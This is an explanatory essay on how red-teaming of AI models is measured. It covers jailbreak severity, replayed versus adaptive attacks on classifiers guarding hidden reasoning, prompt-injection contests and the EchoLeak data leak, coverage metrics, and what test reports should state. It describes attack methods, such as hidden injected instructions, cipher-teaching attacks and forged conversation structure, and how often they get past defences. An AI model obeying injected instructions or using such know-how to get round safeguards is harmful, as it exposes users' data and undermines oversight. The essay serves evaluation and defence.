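The disagreement over those nine results is partly about how much weight to give each jailbreak. Suppose one customer gets the bookshop's chatbot to hint at the ending of a single novel, and another finds a sentence that makes it reveal the ending of any novel in the shop. Both break the rule, so a plain success rate counts them equally, but the shop should fix the second flaw first.

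Anthropic says some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour, while others make a wide range of harmful output available. Developers and governments have no agreed way to describe these differences, so Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for comment. It has also opened a programme for researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

The lack of a common scale has already mattered outside research. Willison (2026) followed a June dispute between Anthropic and the US government involving export controls and the seriousness of a reported Fable jailbreak. Some of Anthropic's models went offline during the dispute. A shared scale would at least have let the two sides argue about the same measurements, though it would not have resolved the political disagreement.

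A severity score also has to combine several measures, including how many requests a jailbreak works on, how much detail it yields and how much skill it takes to use. Two graders can agree on all of these and still disagree about whether a narrow, detailed jailbreak is worse than a broad, vague one, because they weight the measures differently. Comparisons such as Anvil's 23 wins depend on the weights, so a developer should publish the separate parts of the score along with the total.

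### Replayed attacks, adaptive attacks and live traffic

The closest comparison between laboratory results and real use comes from attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude produces reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic hides some of this text from users. Anthropic has built classifiers to stop attackers from extracting it. To test these classifiers, it gave Anvil tasks in mathematics, science and programming and graded how much of the hidden reasoning came out. Leaks above a fixed threshold counted as substantial.

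Anthropic measured each improvement in three ways. It replayed a fixed set of attacks, let Anvil adapt to the new classifiers, and calculated how often extraction succeeded in real requests. 智东西 reports these changes from earlier to later versions of the classifiers:

| Measure | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifiers missed | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
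| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests before half of Anvil's sessions succeeded | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in live traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in live traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. Misses on replayed attacks fell to about an eightieth of their earlier level, while the number of requests Anvil needed only roughly tripled. A developer who looked only at the replay would have thought the problem nearly solved. The live success rate for Opus 5 fell to a little under half its earlier level, which is much closer to the result of the adaptive test.

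Fable 5.1 shows the opposite risk. Extraction in live traffic fell to zero, yet Anvil could still get substantial leaks from the same model in half its sessions with a few thousand requests. Attackers at the time had probably not found what Anvil found, or had stopped trying, so a more determined attacker could still succeed.

Anthropic cautions that it made several other improvements over the same period, so it can't attribute the whole fall in live success to Anvil. The company could have learned more by applying the new classifiers to a random half of accounts first, though few companies would want to leave the other half without them. The attackers could also have changed. If the most skilled ones moved to a different model, the success rate would fall even if the classifiers hadn't improved.

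A live success rate also covers only the attempts a company recognises. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and the company identifies 500, of which 40 succeed. It will report a success rate of 8%. If the other 500 escaped notice because they were better disguised, and half of them worked, the true rate is 29%. Better classifiers might increase the error by stopping the clumsy attacks and leaving the well-disguised ones.

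In these tests, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. The timing of a single first success is largely a matter of luck, so the ratio could easily have been several times larger or smaller. The experts sent their requests over a little more than 27 hours, about one a second, so they must have been using programs of their own. By the time Anvil had also sent about 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 target tasks, which is more persuasive evidence than the ratio. The worst leaks on each side were about equally serious.

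Developers rely on replays partly because adaptive tests take longer. As a compromise, Anthropic uses a library of 79 sessions, each of which gives Anvil a task and a strategy that worked before. This cut a test from about a day to three hours and still ranked versions of the classifiers in the same order. But a library of old strategies can favour a classifier that has learned to block them, so Anthropic will need to keep adding new strategies from full searches.

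### Prompt injection in contests and products

Prompt injection contests usually report the share of submissions that succeed, which tends to be low. Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe a public challenge in which participants had to make an assistant carry out a hidden instruction without showing any sign of it in its final reply. Each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. Even at the lower rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Nasr and colleagues' 500-person competition shows the same gap between the success rate per submission and the eventual result.

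This contest is especially relevant to real use because entrants had to hide their attacks. Someone who receives a normal-looking summary of their email has no reason to report an attack, even if the assistant also forwarded a file. In 2025 the security company Aim Security demonstrated such an attack, EchoLeak. An email could get past a classifier meant to catch injections and make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft learned of the flaw from researchers and fixed it.

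### Attacks that nobody counts

Developers ran or commissioned most of these tests on their own systems. Anthropic set Anvil's goal, built the system, graded the attacks and decided that it had met the goal. Its standard was whether the findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of the bounty, which leaves plenty of room for judgement. The company had a reason to be strict, because an attacker that misses flaws is little use to it, but it also had a public target to meet.

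Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and bars them from revealing jailbreaks without permission, even after the company has fixed them. The questions and the details of the classifiers are also confidential. Publishing them would help attackers, so the secrecy is reasonable, but it makes complaints hard to assess. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported one researcher's allegation that a known jailbreak still worked and that the company had not answered emails about it. That is weak evidence by itself, and checking it would require information that only Anthropic has. The government testers come closest to an independent check, and Anthropic was due to publish a proposal in mid-December on giving outside evaluators deeper access.

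Bounties also attract attackers who differ from criminals. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company kept that bounty invite-only so it could respond to submissions quickly. The people it invited had experience with jailbreaks, wanted the reward and were willing to report what they found. A criminal may have less skill but more time, and will keep a working method private for as long as possible.

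Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Anthropic's *Security* page introduces a September 2026 report on malicious operations that the company identified and disrupted over eight months. These cases show that people misuse guarded models outside the laboratory, but not how often, because the number of known operations rises both when attackers become more active and when investigators get better at finding them.

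Anthropic wants to automate such investigations by January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. But investigations can only cover traffic the company has kept, and Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention". It has acknowledged that extending this to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse.

A developer could estimate how many attacks its monitors miss by planting some of its own in live traffic. If the monitors caught 60 of 100 planted attacks and 30 real ones, the total number of real attacks would be about 50, so about 20 were missed. The estimate works only if the planted attacks are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to check because the developer has never seen the real attacks its monitors miss.

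## How much of an attack space has been tested

People and Anvil together found 54 strategies for getting past Anthropic's classifiers, but that count doesn't show how many they missed. To estimate that, a developer first has to define the attack space, which is the set of all attempts that a specified attacker could make against a specified system. Coverage is how much of that space a set of tests has examined, by a stated measure. Readers can't interpret a claim of 90% coverage unless the report states both the space and the measure.

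### Stating the space

For the bookshop's chatbot, one possible space is every English message of up to 50 words that a customer could type to find out who the killer is. If customers can also write in French, send ten messages in a row or paste in a book review containing hidden instructions, the space is much larger, and tests that covered the original space well may cover very little of it. A tester therefore has to state who the attacker is, what access and goals they have, which languages they use, and how many turns and attempts they get. The tester should also state the system's version and settings, because a filter with its threshold at 3 is a different target from the same filter at 5.

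*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives a good example of such a statement for a program that tests agents for prompt injection. The attacker can place text only where the benchmark allows it. It can't see the target's weights, system prompt or hidden reasoning, and it isn't told which defences are running. But it knows what the user asked for, and after each attempt it learns whether the attack worked and sees what the agent visibly did. Real attackers rarely know this much about their target. Damianakis and Psounis therefore don't treat their success rates as estimates of real-world risk, or as a limit on what a different sort of attacker could do.

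Even a narrow attack space is too large to test completely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Limiting the attacker to known techniques still leaves too many combinations to test. A run of 10,000 attempts covers about one in 800 million of WildTeaming's possible combinations. Wang, Yu and Zhang drew on a list of 397 jailbreak techniques, from which a tester can choose three in about 10 million ways. Combining each choice with their 875 harmful requests gives about 9 billion prompts.

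Testers therefore have to sort prompts into groups or treat their tests as a sample. Every measure of coverage depends on the groups or sampling method they choose.

### How varied the text is

The easiest thing to measure is how much the prompts differ as text. Self-BLEU compares each prompt with all the others. If p_k is the share of a prompt's k-word sequences that also occur in another prompt, then, leaving out a correction for length,

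self-BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n).

A low average is taken to mean a varied set. "Who is the killer?" and "Who was the murderer?" share two of their four words but no two-word sequence, so with n = 2 they score zero, the best possible result, even though they ask the same thing in the same way.

Embedding distance handles synonyms better because it compares meanings. It is the average of

1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

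over all pairs of prompts, where φ(x) is a prompt's embedding. But very different sets can have the same average. Suppose a set contains 50 copies of one message and 50 copies of another, unrelated one. About half the pairs mix the two messages, so the average distance is about 0.5. A set of 100 different prompts, each about 0.5 away from all the others, has the same average.

The Vendi score can distinguish these two sets. The tester makes a table of the similarities between all n prompts, divides it by n and finds its eigenvalues λ. The score is

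V = exp(−Σ λ log λ),

which works as an effective number of different prompts. It is 1 if all the prompts are identical and n if no two are at all alike. The set with two repeated messages scores 2, and the set of 100 different prompts scores about 20.

All three measures can still give a high score to a set that uses only one tactic. Suppose a tester sends the bookshop's chatbot these messages:

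- I'm writing a quiz for my book club. Who killed the vicar?
- Settle a pub bet: which guest poisoned Lady Ashe?
- Seven letters, surname of the lighthouse murderer?

The messages have few words in common and concern different novels, so self-BLEU would be low, the embedding distances would be fairly large and the Vendi score might approach 3. But each message presents the secret as the answer to a game, and a filter trained to flag games might stop all of them. If the tester instead sets the similarity to 1 for prompts that share a tactic and 0 for the rest, the Vendi score falls to 1, but the tester then has to decide what counts as the same tactic.

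Wang and colleagues abandoned word overlap and embedding distance as their main measures of variety for this reason. Damianakis and Psounis add that superficial edits can raise such scores, which matters most when a program is rewarded for raising them. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained on their more varied prompts became safer than models trained on less varied ones. This suggests that variety improves training data, but a set with a high variety score could still miss most of a model's flaws.

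### Counting cells in a grid

A grid measures coverage by categories that someone has chosen, such as the risks and attack styles that Wang and colleagues used, instead of by the distance between texts. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt or, under a stricter rule, a successful prompt. AutoPI uses the stricter rule with a taxonomy called PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how their text is constructed. PIAtlas has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

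The coverage score depends heavily on the size of the cells. Six successful injections, one from each class, would cover 100% of the classes, 18% of the techniques and 5% of the sub-techniques. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage over six threat categories, so a handful of successes could give a score of 100%. It also reports how often each weakness can be triggered again and how far the prompts differ from known attacks, which makes the coverage score more informative.

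Another drawback of counting only successes is that the result depends on the target as well as the tests. An attacker that tried all 132 sub-techniques on a perfectly secure agent would have a coverage of zero. An empty cell can mean that the target resisted, that the attacker wrote a poor prompt or that nobody tried. A tester should therefore publish the share of cells tried, with the number of attempts in each, separately from the share where an attack succeeded.

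Coverage can still show differences that the attack success rate does not. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming project, which counts each combination of a consequence, a method and an environment as a separate vulnerability. A search that only refined known successes had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. ASPIRE also tested three defences that Nasr and colleagues had examined. PIGuard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON and 7.3% for Spotlighting. All three made attacks succeed less often, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once, so an attacker willing to keep trying had as many working methods as before.

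AutoPI writes an injection for every sub-technique and then revises the ones that fail. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while no competing method exceeded 65%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust target, it covered between 25% and 400% more classes than recent adaptive attackers. There are only six classes, so those percentages are consistent with AutoPI covering five and the other attackers covering between one and four.

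These comparisons favor AutoPI because the taxonomy that guides its search is also used to score the programs. Damianakis and Psounis haven't run AutoPI with another taxonomy. A fairer test would sort every program's successes into categories that none of the programs had used.

A full cell may also have been tested too little. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique, forging the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker was free to use that technique but didn't exploit it fully.

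### Testing every pair

AutoPI puts one sub-technique in each injection, whereas a typical hand-collected template combines three techniques from two classes. The 34 techniques can be paired in 561 ways, and the number of possible attacks grows quickly once a tester also varies other features.

Suppose the bookshop wants to test ten goals, ten tactics, eight languages and five conversation lengths, which make 10 × 10 × 8 × 5 = 4,000 combinations. Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, requires only that every two settings from different categories appear together in at least one test. Each prompt contains one of the 100 pairs of a goal and a tactic, so the shop needs at least 100 prompts. A carefully arranged set of 100 can also include the other 300 pairs, such as each tactic in each language.

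Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, give an example of why pairs of settings matter. They tested an attack that teaches the target model a code, then makes the request in it. They varied the number of letters the code left unchanged and the number of teaching examples, with six levels of each. On Mistral-7B, codes that changed at least half the alphabet succeeded on 15% to 28% of requests with one teaching example, but on no more than 2% with several. A tester who tried every code with six examples would have judged these codes nearly harmless. Pairwise testing would have included the settings that worked.

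The bookshop's 100 prompts include only 2.5% of the full combinations. They also contain at most 100 of the 800 possible triples of goal, tactic and language, so they could miss a weakness that requires a particular triple. Software engineers often accept this gap because many program faults depend on only one or two settings. That reasoning may apply less well to language models, since some resist two attacks separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

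Pairwise testing also works best when a fault appears every time the right settings occur. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time, the shop would have to send each prompt nine times to have a 96% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, which raises the total to 900 attempts. Each prompt would still be only one wording of its combination. Klerings and colleagues found that changing a command to a conditional could make a large difference, but a grid with no column for grammar would treat the two as the same test.

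### Combining the variants of one attack

Most attack tools also have settings of their own, and papers often publish only the best result. Maple and colleagues propose two additional figures. The variant sensitivity measure shows how far the best result exceeds the typical one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR.

Union coverage is the share of goals reached by at least one variant:

UC = goals reached by any variant ÷ all goals.

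They ran PAIR with its three published instruction templates and one to three rounds of revision. On Mistral-7B, the best of these nine variants reached 69% of goals and the mean was 39.7%, so the VSM is 0.42. The VSM depends on which variants the tester includes. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 24 of the 36 versions of the code attack never succeeded. Including those 24 raises the VSM from 0.52 to 0.84 but doesn't change what an attacker can do.

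Union coverage is more useful for a defender, but a large value doesn't prove that different variants exploit different weaknesses, because running more variants also gives each goal more attempts. The last column of the table shows the union expected if each variant succeeded independently at its measured rate. For PAIR on Mistral-7B with three rounds, the three templates failed on 47%, 45% and 31% of goals. If these failures were independent, all three would fail together on about 7% of goals.

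| Attack and target | Variants combined | Best variant | Union coverage | Union if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Code attack, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 43% | 64% |

In each case, the variants together succeeded on fewer goals than they would have if their successes were independent, so they tended to succeed on the same goals. Maple and colleagues describe PAIR's templates as complementary, but three runs of the best template might have reached just as many goals. They could test this by running the best variant as many times as there are variants, much as Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing every attack with plain repeats. Maple and colleagues' practical advice is still sound, because a defender who had seen only the 17% for Llama would have underestimated how many requests this attack could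 get answered.

### What a run of failures proves

A tester who finds no successes can still set an upper limit on the success rate. Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the success rate p gives the largest value that the failures leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who makes 3,000 independent attempts without a success can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 0.1% (3/3,000).

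The limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If the bookshop picks 3,000 messages at random from ordinary customers and none gets a spoiler, it has learned that few ordinary messages do, but someone trying to get a spoiler will write different ones. A rate of 0.1% is also an average, so one prompt in a thousand could work every time. A service that received a million prompts a day from the same source could have up to 1,000 successes a day without contradicting the test.

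Repeating prompts weakens the limit. If the 3,000 attempts are 300 prompts sent ten times each, and each prompt either always works or always fails, the tester has only 300 independent results, so the limit rises to 1%. Neither the rule nor the forecasts for Best-of-N attacks apply to an attacker that learns from refusals.

The rule also shows that a few failed attempts per cell prove little. If a tester tries a cell once and fails, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the attack's success rate. Wang, Yu and Zhang try each prompt 40 times, and if all 40 attempts fail, the limit is about 7%. The bookshop would need 12 million failed attempts to get the limit below 0.1% for each of its 4,000 combinations.

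If the judge catches only a share c of real successes, the limit rises further, to 3/(n × c). The least sensitive judge in Bin Safi's comparison recorded a success rate of 1.0% where human readers estimated about 27%, so its c was at most about 0.04. If that judge recorded 3,000 failures and no successes, we could conclude only that the true rate was probably below about 2.7%.

### Kinds of attack that nobody has seen

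When an attacker does succeed, the tester can ask how many of the successes are alike. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a method for this while breaking codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

kinds seen exactly once ÷ total successes.

Suppose a red team has found 500 successful attacks, and 40 of them are the only example of their kind. If the last attack found was equally likely to be any of the 500, there is a 40 in 500 chance that it was of a new kind. About 8% of further successes should therefore be of new kinds. If a success takes 50 attempts on average, the team should expect to need about 625 attempts to find the next new kind, and it can use this estimate to decide when to stop.

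But that 8% of future successes could come from one unseen kind of attack or from a thousand rare ones. The estimate also depends on the attacker as much as on the target. An attacker with mode collapse might produce 500 successes with one trick. No kind of attack then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero and the search looks complete, even though the attacker has only stopped trying other kinds.

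Comparing two attackers gives some protection against this. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish appear in a later catch. If one search finds n₁ kinds of attack, another finds n₂, and m kinds appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

智东西 reports that people found 48 strategies and Anvil found 36, with 30 in common. People had therefore found 83% of Anvil's strategies. If they found the same share of all strategies, the total would be about 58 (48 × 36 ÷ 30). People and Anvil together found 54, which would be 94% of that total and leave about four undiscovered.

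The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the two sides find strategies independently. People who know about jailbreaks are likely to try the same opening ideas that researchers give Anvil, and some strategies are easier for everybody to think of. Both effects increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

The error could be large. Suppose 27 of the 30 shared strategies are well-known ones that both sides were bound to try. People then found 21 less obvious strategies and Anvil found nine, with three in common. The formula gives 21 × 9 ÷ 3 = 63 less obvious strategies, and adding the 27 well-known ones makes 90. Estimated coverage falls from 94% to 60%, although the observed counts are the same. The figure of 27 is hypothetical, but it is consistent with the totals.

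The estimate also leaves out strategies that neither side could have found, such as one requiring a language that no participant spoke and that Anvil never tried. More attempts by the same two sides wouldn't reveal these strategies, so a developer would need testers with different knowledge or tools to find them.

Errors in Claude's sorting could make the estimate too low or too high. If Claude wrongly treated five pairs of different strategies as shared, the correct overlap would be 25 and the estimate would rise to 69. If it split strategies that were the same, the correct estimate would be lower. The estimate could also be too high if people and Anvil tended to find different strategies for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Given the large overlap, it seems more likely that they tended to find the same ones, which would make the estimate too low, so 58 is best read as a rough minimum.

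### What a report should state

A coverage claim is useful only if others can check it. The information needed to check the claim for the bookshop's pairwise test would fit in a short table.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Chatbot version 14, with the filter's threshold at 3 |
| Attacker and access | A customer who sees only the replies |
| Goals | The culprits in ten named novels |
| Languages and turns | Eight languages; conversations of one to five messages |
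| Source of the prompts | A language model given a fixed list of ten tactics |
| Budget | 100 scripted conversations, each run nine times |
| Judge | Two members of staff who have read the books, with their rate of disagreement |
| Measure of coverage | All 400 pairs of settings tried; 100 of 4,000 full combinations tried |
| Results | Successes and attempts for each conversation |
| Left out | Pasted text, images, and attackers who revise their messages after a refusal |

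With this information, a reader can recalculate the coverage, work out an upper limit on the success rate of any conversation that never succeeded, and see that the test gives no evidence about pasted reviews. The shop should choose its categories before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could merge the cells it failed to fill and report a higher percentage.

Some published tests already report much of this. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports testing three Claude models with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. It counts an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agree. The "surface" it measures is therefore the part those four families can reach, and the strict judging rule may miss borderline successes.

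For human red teaming of its newer classifiers, Anthropic specifies eight questions, access through its API, and a threshold of half the score an unguarded model would get. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it passes that threshold on more than five questions. An attack could therefore pass on five questions without counting, so "no high-risk vulnerability" is a much weaker claim than "no successful answers".

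Totals of testing effort are also rough, because they depend on how effort is defined. Anthropic counted queries only from participants whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. That rule could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the classifiers, and so understate the effort that mattered most. For its earlier bounty, Anthropic estimated hours by dividing time into equal blocks and counting each block in which a participant sent at least one query. It chose the block length to match the hours participants reported in a survey, which they may have exaggerated.

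Maple and colleagues ask for the success rate of every variant tested, along with the best, the mean and the union. This takes little extra work, because a team that chose its best variant by experiment already has the data. The team also has to record which goals each variant reached to calculate the union, because it can't tell from the percentages alone how much the successes overlap.

Damianakis and Psounis published their code and the attacks it generated, so others can sort those attacks into different categories and recalculate coverage. A company testing a live product has good reason to keep its working attacks private, but it can still publish the number of attempts and successes in each cell and let an outside evaluator check a random sample of the prompts against the categories and the judge's decisions.
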